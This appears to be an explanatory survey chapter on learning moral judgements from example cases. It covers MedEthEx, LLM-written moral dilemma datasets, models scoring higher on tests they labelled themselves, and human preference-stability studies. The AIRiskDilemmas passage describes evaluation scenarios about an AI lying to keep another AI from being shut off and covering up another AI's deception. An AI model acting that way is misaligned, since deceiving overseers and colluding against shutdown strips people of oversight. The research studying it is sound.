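MedEthEx, an early program for advising on medical ethics, learned a principle from an ethicist's answers to only four of the 18 possible cases of a single dilemma (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006, *An Approach to Computing Ethics*). In this dilemma, a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The cases vary in how much harm the refusal would cause (none, some or severe), how much improvement in quality of life the patient would forgo (none, some or significant), and whether the refusal is fully autonomous, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations.

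| What the patient refuses, and why | Harm | Improvement lost | Fully autonomous | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, for long-standing religious reasons | Severe | Significant | Yes | Accept |
| Relief from the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | None | Some | No | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, in denial about having cancer | Some | Some | No | Try again |
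| Safe surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, probably because of depression | None | Significant | No | Try again |

Under the rule the program produced, a health worker should try again if a patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and would either cause any harm or lose a significant improvement. The rule answers all 18 cases.

The labels alone could not have settled the other fourteen cases, since there are 16,384 ways to answer them. Most of the answers follow from an assumption that Anderson and colleagues call common sense: if an action is right, it remains right when the duties favour it at least as strongly. A doctor who should accept a fully autonomous refusal that leads to death should also accept one with less at stake, which settles eight more cases. Applying the same reasoning to the second and third examples settles another four.

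In the two remaining cases, a refusal that is not fully autonomous would cause some or severe harm without losing any improvement in quality of life. The program outputs "try again" in both because none of its examples rules this out. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that such extensions can be somewhat speculative, and the program revises its principle if it is given a counterexample.

The choice of examples also helped. Four cases drawn at random would include the religious refusal only 22 per cent of the time, and that case settles eight others. MedEthEx shows that a few well-chosen examples can settle many other cases in a small case space, given a strong and plausible assumption, but it is not evidence that four cases would be enough elsewhere.

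Anderson and colleagues rejected a weighted sum as too limited, and their four cases support them. Let h, q and a be the weights of avoiding harm, improving quality of life and respecting autonomy. Their scores then require the following:

- Antibiotic: 3a > 4h + 4q
- Virus: 2a > 2q
- Chemotherapy: 2h + 2q > 2a
- Surgery: 4q > 2a

The chemotherapy case makes h + q greater than a, so the antibiotic case requires 3a > 4a, which is possible only if a is negative. The virus and surgery cases put a between q and 2q, so a must be positive, and no set of weights can fit all four cases.

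Whether people seem to weigh considerations or to rank them can depend on numbers that the designer assigned before any learning took place. In Anderson and colleagues' scores, accepting a patient's refusal of treatment has an advantage in autonomy of 3 if the refusal is fully autonomous and 2 otherwise. If the 3 were a 9, weights of 4 for harm, 2 for quality of life and 3 for autonomy would reproduce all 18 answers.

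The program's rules also apply to score combinations outside the 18 cases. One rule favours any action that scores at least 3 points higher on autonomy than the alternative, regardless of the harm it causes. That is reasonable when competent adults decide about their own bodies, but less so when a patient with a dangerous infection refuses isolation and others are harmed. Anderson and colleagues planned to test whether the principle held in other dilemmas involving the same duties.

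### Features that change direction

MedEthEx is built on the assumption that preventing harm never counts against an action. Some philosophers would reject any such assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) defines generalists as those who think morality is best understood in terms of principles, and particularists as those who deny this. It calls Aristotle a forefather of particularism because he held that moral generalisations are true only "for the most part".

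The particularist Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature may be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. *Problems for Hard Moral Particularism* gives the example of someone who has promised to pick up a friend and discovers that the friend is planning a terrorist attack. The promise no longer gives any reason to go. If Dancy is right, a model could be trained on a thousand cases in which a promise counts in favour of an act, and there would still be no guarantee that a promise does so in the next case.

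Generalists usually reply by putting the exception into the principle. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, "killing is wrong" becomes "killing is wrong except in self-defence". A learner can learn this exception if its training data include killings in self-defence and its form allows one feature to change the effect of another.

As a rough guide, the table of sample sizes shows that 267 noise-free cases are enough when the verdict depends on any three of ten features, even if those three reverse one another's effects in every possible way. If all ten can interact without limit, the learner needs to have seen nearly every case. Particularism therefore threatens learning from examples only in its stronger versions, in which no short list contains everything that could change a feature's effect. Handling ordinary exceptions such as self-defence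 is a practical problem that calls for more varied cases.

A generalist can also make a feature count the same way in every case by building the moral judgement into its definition. *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* points out that if "murder" means wrongful killing, everyone can accept that murder is always wrong, but the claim is uninformative. Feature lists can have the same defect. MedEthEx receives "fully autonomous" as an input, although deciding whether a frightened or misinformed patient is choosing autonomously may be the hardest part of the dilemma. If the input already contains the moral judgement, the learner has little left to learn.

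Dancy suggested that neural networks might help to explain how people could classify cases in a way compatible with particularism. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini (2010) questioned this using his own networks, which classify moral cases. His argument relies on "surveyable" standards, meaning standards of limited length and complexity. A network that contains no written rules may still behave exactly as if it followed a surveyable standard. A few examples of killing and letting die could fit both a surveyable standard with exceptions and a pattern that no surveyable standard describes. Finding out which one the network had learned would require further cases chosen to separate the two.

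### Features missing from the description

Adding cases cannot make up for a feature that the description leaves out. Suppose the judge in the treatment example also gives a weight of 1.5 to a promise of treatment, but the data do not record promises. The effect on the learner depends on how the hospital makes these promises.

If no patient in the sample has received a promise, the data contain no evidence of the missing weight. If the hospital makes promises at random, their effect looks like additional inconsistency in the judge. If the hospital always makes a promise to whichever patient has waited longer, the learner will give waiting time a weight of 2.5 (1 for waiting plus 1.5 for the promise). It will then predict this judge's choices at this hospital as well as any learner could. But at a hospital that makes no promises, it will favour the second patient in (1, −1, 0), whereas the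 judge would favour the first.

Nowak describes a real omission of this kind in AllotNet. Its moral part has no feature for the number of people in a household, so closing the same share of a shortfall counts equally for a household of two and a household of eight. By his formula, the basic needs of eight adults cost a little over three times as much as those of two. The planner ranks aid packages by score per dollar, so it tends to favour small households. Training on another hundred million simulated choices would not correct this, because the model has no way to represent household size.

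### Choosing which cases to include

When the space is small, a researcher can include every case. A program can label them all with almost no effort, but a person answering 60 questions a day, as in the kidney study, would need more than two weeks to label 1,024 cases. Including every case also leaves no unseen cases to test generalisation, and it covers only the values the researcher listed for each feature. In the 27-case world, it would not have distinguished weighing from strict priority.

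A covering array is a small set of cases that includes every combination of values for every pair of features, or for every triple if the designer wants more coverage. Six cases are enough to cover all the pairs for ten yes-or-no features. The first case has none of the features, and each feature is present in three of the other five. There are exactly ten ways to choose three cases out of five, so each feature can have a different set of three. Any two features are then both absent in the first case and both present in at least one other, because two sets of three out of five must overlap. Each also appears in at least one case without the other.

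This takes very few cases, but a rule may depend on more than two features. None of the six cases has more than six features present, so if a positive verdict requires seven, all six labels will be negative. In the 27-case world, nine cases cover every pair of values. One such set consists of (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 0), plus the negatives of the last four. It contains neither of the two cases in which dependants determine the verdict.

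Holding out combinations measures generalisation but does not improve coverage. The researcher removes a whole kind of conflict from the training data and uses it as the test. In the treatment example, the researcher could hold out the six cases in which one patient would benefit more and the other has waited longer. A learner with weights of 1 for benefit, 2 for waiting and 0.5 for dependants would give the best answer in every remaining case that has one, but the wrong answer in all six held-out cases. A random split would probably leave some of those conflicts in the training set and hide the problem.

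Even an ideal learner can fail such a test if the training labels are noise-free, because it has to guess whether benefit outweighs waiting. With random labels and the right choice formula, the remaining 21 cases do contain that information, so failure would count against the learner.

Active learning, in which earlier answers determine the next question, works well when a researcher has a few candidate rules in mind. A consistent judge's answer to (0.1, −1, 0) would show whether the judge follows the weighted sum or strict priority, which no number of answers to the original 27 cases could show. Zhang and Conitzer consider this approach natural for a site like the Moral Machine, whose designers control which scenes visitors see.

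They also point out that the best questions depend on the rules under consideration, so researchers considering different rules may not be able to reuse the answers. Random cases are less efficient but serve more purposes. The learner's accuracy on actively chosen questions is also a poor estimate of its accuracy on ordinary cases, so a researcher still needs a separate random test set.

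## Cases and labels written by language models

Steging and colleagues could build a test for the pension age because they knew the rule that had labelled their cases. When a language model supplies the labels, nobody knows such a rule. The labels come from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and no one can look up how much weight the model gives to a promise or a threat. Researchers can still measure how accurately a learned model predicts the labels, but they can't check whether it has recovered the rule behind them, because they have no known rule to compare it with.

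Researchers then have to infer the generator's assumptions from its output, and they can start by counting. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which trains language models on moral dilemmas, took 185 dilemmas from old books and tallied their sources and values. *Les Misérables* supplied the largest share. Compassion was the most frequent competing value, while moral discipline appeared in only 14 dilemmas. A model trained on this set will get much more practice with some conflicts than with others.

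The hidden rule can also change when a company updates its model. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) tested 52 models on Moral Machine scenes. One release of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers over pedestrians, and a later release favoured pedestrians just as strongly. Whatever the cause, a learner trained on cases labelled by the first release could not have learned the preference behind test labels from the second.

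Researchers use language models as generators in three ways, which leave different amounts of the work to the model.

| Design | What the researcher fixes | Where the labels come from | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes cases and people label them | Topics or principles | Human annotators | Agreement with the annotators |
| The model fills in a template | The moral structure of each case | The template, which records the structure but not the verdict | Sensitivity to the planted structure |
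| The model writes cases and labels | Instructions and starting questions | The model | Agreement with the model |

### People label the model's cases

MoralChoice is an early dataset of the first kind. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues built it to survey 28 language models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). They started from ten rules proposed by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not break your promises". For the clear cases, they gave GPT-4 one rule at a time and asked for 25 scenarios per request, each with one action that follows the rule and a worse one that breaks it. GPT-4 wrote 1,142 scenarios this way. The researchers removed incoherent cases and near-duplicates, three paid annotators judged each remaining case, and 687 were kept. In one of them, a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them.

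For the ambiguous cases, the researchers used an older model, text-davinci-003. Without examples, its scenarios lacked quality and variety, so they wrote 100 by hand and put five in each prompt. The model generated 2,000 more, of which 680 remained after review. The paper gives the dataset's total as 1,767, but its two parts, of 687 and 680 scenarios, add up to 1,367. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) gives the same two counts, so the total is probably a mistake.

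Annotators also answered ten yes-or-no questions about rule violations, such as whether an action deceives someone or breaks the law. All three agreed on 83 per cent of these labels for the clear scenarios and 70 per cent for the ambiguous ones. The labels don't determine which action is right in the ambiguous scenarios, so only the 687 clear scenarios have an answer key.

People influenced that answer key only by filtering out scenarios. The prompt told GPT-4 that "someone with commonsense would choose Action 1". Annotators were then asked whether Action 1 was clearly preferable, and the scenario was dropped if the majority did not think so. The dataset therefore contains no case in which GPT-4 intended one answer and most annotators rejected it. GPT-4 was also one of the 28 models surveyed, and even a model with eccentric moral views would do well on a test from which its disagreements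 with people had been removed.

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to write morally difficult scenarios and lines of reasoning about them. Some of the reasoning was deliberately wrong but plausible, which gave the human judges more to reject. The judges who rated the reasoning came from a pool of eight people, all graduate students or above.

### The model fills in a template

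*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) presents OffTheRails, a dataset whose moral structure was fixed before GPT-4 wrote any of the text. The cases vary three factors: whether a harm is a means to a good outcome or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent causes it or fails to prevent it. For each story, GPT-4 writes the agent, the action, the harm, the good outcome and the other possible causes of the harm. A program then joins these pieces into eight versions, one for each combination of factors, so fifty stories make 400 test items.

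In one story, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which would close it to residents for a while. In the avoidable version, the park stays open if she declines, but in the unavoidable version, residents lose access anyway because the city has ordered construction work.

The template sets the structure of each story but provides no correct verdict. A researcher can therefore test whether a model's judgement depends on avoidability, which is a modest form of recovery, but not whether the model gives avoidability the right weight. Fränken and colleagues asked 100 people to rate 80 items from ten of the fifty stories; the other forty have no human ratings. The participants found avoidable harm less permissible than unavoidable harm, and harm used as a means slightly less permissible than harm as a side effect. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed the same pattern.

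GPT-4 did not reliably distinguish the "means" and "side effect" versions when it had to write both in one reply, so the researchers requested them separately and supervised that stage.

The template also introduces an unintended difference between actions and omissions. In the versions where Noor fails to prevent the harm, a colleague renovates the park, so a second person may be to blame. Fränken and colleagues had predicted that people would judge harmful actions more harshly than omissions, but they report no credible effect, and their estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. They mention the extra person as a possible reason.

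Other templates leave more to the model. The prompt in *Right vs. Right* (2024) names a domain and two conflicting values, and the model determines how they conflict. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) had GPT-4.1 Mini write three requests for moral advice for each pairing of 23 dilemmas with ten relationships, such as partner or coworker, for a total of 690. This grid covers every combination but doesn't control what other details the model adds. If the stories about coworkers usually involved money, for example, a learner could confuse the effect of the relationship with that of money.

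### The model writes the cases and the labels

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write both the cases and the labels for their dataset, AIRiskDilemmas. They started with 1,040 yes-or-no questions from an existing test, such as whether a model would lie to keep another AI from being shut off. Claude turned each question into ten detailed dilemmas, and the researchers drew 3,000 of these at random. Claude then listed the values that supported each action and sorted them into 16 classes, including Truthfulness, Care and Privacy.

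In one dilemma, an AI discovers that another AI has exaggerated how well an experimental drug works, but terminally ill children will die without the drug. If the tested model chooses to report the exaggeration, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. Chiu and colleagues gave the dilemmas to more than 20 models and used the Elo rating system from chess to rank the values by their wins and losses in each model's choices. When asked directly, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th of 16 values, but it came first in the rankings based on their choices.

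These rankings depend on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels. Two human annotators rated how well the listed values supported the actions in 150 of the 3,000 dilemmas, and the average rating was 4.25 out of 5. The listed values therefore mostly fit, but these ratings can't show whether Claude left any out.

The labels also don't record how much is at stake. Suppose Claude tends to write dilemmas in which a breach of privacy is serious and brings little benefit. Almost any model would then appear to put privacy first, and the ranking would reflect Claude's dilemmas as much as the model's priorities. All the flagship models in the study ranked Privacy first or second. Chiu and colleagues suggest this is because developers emphasise data protection, which may well be true, but dilemmas of this kind could produce the same result.

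A formal consistency check can't replace human judges here, because a set of logical formulas can be consistent and still express an abhorrent moral view. *Consistency Is Not Validity* filters its dilemmas with Z3, a program that tests whether a set of formulas can all be true together, and 156 of the 185 dilemmas from books passed.

### Do models do better on their own tests?

Testing a model on questions it labelled itself is the clearest case of the inverse crime, because the generator and the learner are the same model. The experiments that measure the resulting advantage cover other subjects, where right answers are easier to establish than in morality.

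In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and QwQ-32B. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models to correct for the test's difficulty. This ratio was higher on the model's own test than on a human-made test, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that matched the reference models' average on the human-made mathematics test would therefore typically score about 10 per cent above their average on its own test.

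To find out why, they let a model supply only one ingredient of the test at a time.

| Ingredient supplied by the tested model | Advantage in mathematics | Advantage in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Writing style | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Labels matter most because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 88 of 100 questions correctly but make their 12 mistakes on different questions. If the first model writes the answer key and later gives the same answers, it scores 100. The second model is equally accurate but scores 76, because it loses marks on its own 12 mistakes and on the 12 questions where the key is wrong.

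In mathematics, someone can find the 12 wrong labels by calculation, but a moral label may just be the model's opinion, and no calculation would reveal that. The advantage could therefore be larger on moral tests. Testing this would require an experiment like Yuan and colleagues' in which people also labelled the moral cases.

A model's advantage on texts it wrote can be larger when it also grades the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for translation, translate one another's texts and grade the results. Averaged over four languages, each model came first on its own benchmark, and Claude Opus 4 came last on the other two. All three had a smaller advantage on their own texts when an independent program did the grading. The source languages included Bemba and Aymara, for which the models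 have little training data. Xu and colleagues report that model-specific habits are minimal in languages with plenty of data, so the effect may be much weaker on dilemmas written in English.

Models related to the one that wrote the labels may benefit too. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated how much models favour their own answers after accounting for answer quality. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. If a researcher labels moral cases with one GPT model, and other GPT models agree with the labels more often than Llama models do, this is weak evidence that the GPT models judge better.

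### How varied the generated cases are

Asking a model for variety has limited effect. Xu and colleagues prompted three models to vary topic, length and style, but each model's texts still resembled one another, even across topics, more than they resembled the other models' texts. All three also used a narrower vocabulary than human writers did.

To reduce repetition in MoralChoice, Scherrer and colleagues compared how often each word appeared in the clear scenarios and dropped one of any pair that was too similar. They still list lack of diversity as a limitation, since they had not controlled which professions and contexts appeared. Comparing words also misses scenarios that pose the same moral problem in different words. One of their scenarios concerns a lifeguard who leaves a crowded beach to join friends in the water. A story about a night watchman who leaves a warehouse to go drinking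 would share few words with it but would add little to a moral test.

The 3,000 dilemmas in AIRiskDilemmas are sampled from a pool with ten versions of each starting question, so about 95 per cent of them should share a starting question with at least one other dilemma in the sample. To prevent leakage between training and test data, dilemmas from the same starting question should all go into the same set.

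### Changing the wording but not the case

In many moral tests, a model picks one of two labelled options, and the labels can affect its choice more than the content of the options. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an experiment by Takemoto in which Llama 2 7B answered 50,000 Moral Machine questions by choosing "Case 1" or "Case 2". They found almost the same preferences as he had. When they changed only the labels, to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of the model's preferences reversed, because it almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer.

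A model's habit of choosing one label can look like a moral preference if the generator puts one kind of outcome under that label more often. Oh and Demberg found this imbalance in Takemoto's generator. For example, if the outcome that saves the elderly is Case 1 in 60 per cent of the scenes about age, a model that always answers "Case 1" will seem to favour the elderly. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenes, some models no longer showed a significant preference on several dimensions.

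The larger study by bin Ahmad and Takemoto used the same prompts as the earlier experiment, so the objection may apply to some of its results too, though it is less plausible for the strongest ones. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always saving one side, GPT-4 scored above 0.9 for saving humans rather than pets, compared with 0.6 for human respondents. A model that ignored the scenes could reach that figure only if the option that saved the humans nearly always had the same label. But GPT-4's slight preference for less fit people, at 0.1, could easily be due to the format.

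Scherrer and colleagues anticipated that a model's answer could depend on the form of the question, so they asked about every scenario in six forms, using three phrasings and both orders of the options, and averaged the answers. Three small OpenAI models were confident in each form but gave different answers in different forms, even in the clear cases. Averaging is sensible for a survey, but for producing labels it may be better to discard any case whose label changes with the form, since otherwise the learner partly learns the effects of prompt format.

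This would probably remove many of the hard cases. Oh and Demberg found that models were highly accurate across different wordings when the scenes did not involve a dilemma, so labels from language models are probably most dependable where moral considerations don't conflict.

### What makes generated data credible

The usual arguments for generated cases are cost, control and novelty. Cost is a good reason to have a model write the cases, but a weaker reason to have it label them. Scherrer and colleagues paid $4,600 for all their annotation, about $3.40 per scenario kept. At that rate, three people could have labelled every dilemma in AIRiskDilemmas for about $10,000, though longer texts would take more time.

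The main advantage of templates is control. A template can produce eight versions of Noor's story that differ only in the factors of interest, and no one could find such a set in newspapers.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses MoralChoice instead of famous dilemmas such as the trolley problem, partly because its cases are more novel. That reason is weaker now than it was in 2023, because the dataset has been public for years and newer models may have trained on it. Recent human writing can also be new to a model. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,939 posts from early 2025 in which Reddit users ask whether they behaved badly, along with other users' verdicts. These posts will also stop being new to models, but a generator can keep producing new cases.

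Having people relabel the cases is the most direct check, but its value depends on what the annotators see. In MoralChoice and AIRiskDilemmas, they judged an answer they had been shown. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) warns that options written by a model may seem persuasive while reflecting "model-specific priorities or normative biases", so annotators may accept an answer they would not have given themselves. Having them label the cases without seeing the model's answer would be a stricter test.

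A small check can also miss errors. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, two people checked a random 100 of the 690 requests. Even if such a sample contains no errors, the error rate in the full set could still be almost 3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), and those errors might all concern the same kind of case.

Using several generators reduces the influence of any one of them. For this reason, *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) used o4-mini, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet to write a total of 600 dilemmas. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the models paraphrased one another's questions and revised their labels. Pooling the resulting tests from three generators left an average advantage of 0.031, and pooling tests from seven reduced it to 0.008.

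Pooling labels from several models cancels only the biases that differ between them. On the ambiguous scenarios in MoralChoice, the answers of GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 had a correlation of 0.75 or more for every pair. A panel of these four would have produced consistent labels, but that consistency might only have reflected similar training.

Templates also let a researcher test whether changing a single feature changes a model's answer, but only if the rest of the text stays the same. The example of Noor's colleague shows how easily other details can change too, so someone should read the versions side by side and list every difference before giving them to a model.

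## From the generator's answers to real moral judgement

Suppose a developer trains a learner on invented kidney cases, measures its accuracy at 95 per cent, and recommends it to a hospital as a source of sound moral advice. The recommendation needs four premises:

1. The learner reproduces the generator's answers on cases from the sampler.
2. The hospital's cases resemble those cases.
3. The generator judges as people do.
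4. People's judgements are the right standard.

The accuracy score is direct evidence only for the first premise. The second depends on coverage. The other two are about people, and a purely synthetic test doesn't involve any.

Suppose the hospital's cases resemble the sample, and the generator gives the same answer as a typical doctor in 80 per cent of them. If each case has two possible answers, a learner that matches the generator in 95 per cent of cases will agree with the doctor in between 75 and 85 per cent. It reaches 85 per cent only if all its departures from the generator fall in cases where the generator and the doctor disagree. A learner with perfect accuracy would agree with the doctor in exactly 80 per cent. To do reliably better, the developer has to improve the generator, which requires data on real choices.

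### Whether people add up weights

Most generators of moral choices use a weighted sum, so it matters whether real choices follow one. Kim and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones, and their model's accuracy kept rising as they added respondents. However, all four models are weighted sums, so comparing them can show whether sharing information between respondents helps, but not whether a different kind of model would have predicted better.

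Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, made that comparison on 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their weighted sum had 22 weights: one for each of the twenty characters, one for making the car swerve, and one for crossing against the signal. They compared it with a neural network with over 3,000 parameters, which received the same facts about each scene and could combine them in any way. The weighted sum predicted better on small samples, but extra data hardly improved it. The network kept improving with more data and eventually predicted better. People's answers therefore contain systematic patterns that this weighted sum misses.

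It is harder to find out what those patterns are. The obvious approach is to look at the scenes where the simple model differs most from the data. But if 70 per cent of all people would save the group on the left, a sample of 100 could easily show anything from 61 to 79 per cent. Among a very large number of different scenes, many of the biggest differences will be accidents of this kind. Let f be the true value for a scene, g the simple model's prediction, and σ² the variance of the noise in the data. The expected squared difference between model and data is then

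E[(f − g)²] + σ²

Agrawal and colleagues therefore compare the simple model with the network's predictions instead of with the data. This removes σ² but adds the network's errors, so it helps only when the network has been trained on enough data to make those errors small. They assume the errors are small enough once the network predicts better than the simple model.

The scene with the largest difference shows why the precaution is useful. A car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and on the other side are a dog and three cats. According to the data, over 99 per cent of 649 respondents chose to let the four people die. The simple model strongly predicted the opposite, and the network's prediction was fairly close to that. Agrawal and colleagues use the scene to illustrate noise, but chance alone could hardly make 649 people nearly unanimous, so a fault in how the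 site displayed or recorded the scene seems more likely. Under either explanation, matching this human label would make a model worse at predicting moral judgement.

The researchers used the network as a guide to add principles to the simple model that apply when the two groups differ in something such as age or sex. These principles closed much of the gap between the simple model and the network. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths had described the aim of this procedure in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) as a model that predicts well but is simple enough to explain people's decisions. Neither the simple model nor the network has any information about the individual respondent, which limits the accuracy of both. If people split 75 to 25 on average across scenes, no such model can score above 75 per cent.

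This result is fairly encouraging for anyone writing a generator, because a sum over characters needs only a modest number of extra terms to come close to the best prediction available for this kind of scene. It is weaker evidence about how individuals decide, since a model can predict the majority's choice well even if few people reach their own choice by adding.

### Whether the weights stay the same

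Simulated judges usually keep the same weights throughout. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether real people do too, using the kidney study's ten daily sessions of 60 comparisons. Every session repeated the same six comparisons, with the patients and features rearranged to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which described the patients by different features.

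In one repeated comparison from the second study, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, has waited five years, has an elderly dependant and is underweight. The second would gain 20 years, has waited three, has no dependants and is obese. Participants split 53 to 47 in favour of the first patient, and the average participant gave their usual answer 86 per cent of the time. On comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, that figure was above 99 per cent. But only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six repeated comparisons.

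Haste does not seem to explain the changes. In this comparison, participants spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the others. When asked in a window to confirm a choice, they went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials.

Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models agreed across all possible comparisons. To estimate how much disagreement would arise just from having so few answers per session, they also simulated a judge who always follows one fixed order of priorities. These are the average rates of agreement for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

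| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of the simulated judge | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Two sessions of the same person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |

More than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions would therefore appear even if the person were perfectly consistent. Boerstler and colleagues take the rest as evidence that people change their decision-making model between sessions. It might also arise because people keep the same weights but answer close cases inconsistently, which makes the fitted models less precise. A simulated judge with fixed weights and a realistic amount of randomness would have been a better comparison.

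The table also understates how consistent people are with themselves. Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agree with themselves only about six percentage points more often than with other people. But they trained each model on all of a person's sessions when comparing different people (the bottom row), and on only one session when comparing a person with themselves. The models in the bottom row therefore had several times as much data, which reduces the disagreement caused by poor estimates.

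*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with more people. Of the 1,410 who started, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and the results cover only those 404. When a comparison was repeated, they departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, most often when many features conflicted. Models fitted to the same person's sessions also agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

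The researchers split participants at the median by the stability of their answers, and again by the stability of their fitted models. For the 153 people who were unstable on both measures, a neural model trained on the person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the 147 who were stable on both. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict answers that vary at random. But in three of the four sessions used to train a model, the unstable group's errors also became more frequent as more questions separated the test from the training data. Changing weights would produce this increase, and growing fatigue might too, but constant wavering would not.

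A generator with fixed weights and random choices can imitate people who waver over close calls, but not people whose weights drift from week to week. A researcher could easily add drift, but would have to decide how it works, and the data do not show how. Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone.

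### What people say they are doing

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. Participants compared five descriptions of decision strategies with their own, and many chose the one that assigns weights to features and adds them up. But none of them could give precise weights, and their reasons in particular cases often did not fit that description.

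Half of the participants applied a threshold to a feature or treated it non-linearly in some other way. One saw no moral difference between a patient with one child and a patient with two, because the suffering would be enormous in either case. Others counted dependants only if the patient was young. Some considered waiting time only once it reached about five years, a figure based on the interviewers telling everyone that patients survive on dialysis for five to ten years on average. Four participants changed their minds during the interview. One had said that working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

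One participant's rule cannot come from a weighted sum at all. This person put years of life first and looked at the number of dependants only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and consider three patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 0 |

A and B would gain a similar number of years, so A wins by having more dependants. B beats C for the same reason. But C would gain eight more years than A, a large enough difference that C beats A. Any generator that gives each patient a single score could not produce this pattern, although each of the three choices is easy to defend.

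Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that first learns how a person transforms each feature, for example with a threshold, and then adds up the results. They tested it on Boerstler and colleagues' participants and on five simulated judges who use rules taken from the interviews. One simulated judge gives a patient one point for having more years to gain than the other patient, one for having dependants, and one for having waited more than six years. The judge then adds a random amount to the difference between the two scores, so a patient one point ahead wins about 84 per cent of the time.

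| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Learned transformations, then a sum | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The new model beats a weighted sum by four percentage points on the simulated judges, but by only one point or not at all on real people. A researcher who had seen only the synthetic result would have expected a much larger improvement. Perhaps real people apply their thresholds less strictly than the simulated judges do, or perhaps few of the random comparisons depended on a threshold.

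The new model may still describe people better. In the version fitted to one participant, extra years of life mattered only for patients without dependants, and one dependant counted for nearly as much as two. But this version was 78 per cent accurate, compared with 76 for the weighted sum, and accuracy varied by about five points between random splits of the data, so the evidence for such a detailed account is weak. Cousins and colleagues could check that the learned thresholds matched the planted ones for the simulated judge, but they had no such check for the participant. The new model also could not represent the circular choices among A, B and C, because it too gives every patient a score.

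### Tests that compare a generator with people

The most direct test is to ask people to judge the generator's own cases, without involving the learner. In the 27-case world, the generator chooses the first patient 73 per cent of the time when that patient would benefit more and the second has waited longer. If 400 people judged a description of this case, the share choosing the first patient would normally fall within about four percentage points of the true share, which is close enough to tell 73 per cent from 65. The researcher would also need to ask some people more than once, because one answer per person can't distinguish a population in which 73 per cent of people always choose the first patient from one in which everyone does so 73 per cent of the time.

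Researchers more often fit a model to some of a person's judgements and predict the rest. This tests the model's assumed form on the same people and the same kinds of case used to fit it. The test is easy to run and a bad result is informative, but a good result is hard to interpret unless some cases appear twice to show how consistently the person answers. On the controversial kidney comparisons, even someone who knew each participant's usual answer could have predicted their responses correctly only 86 to 88 per cent of the time.

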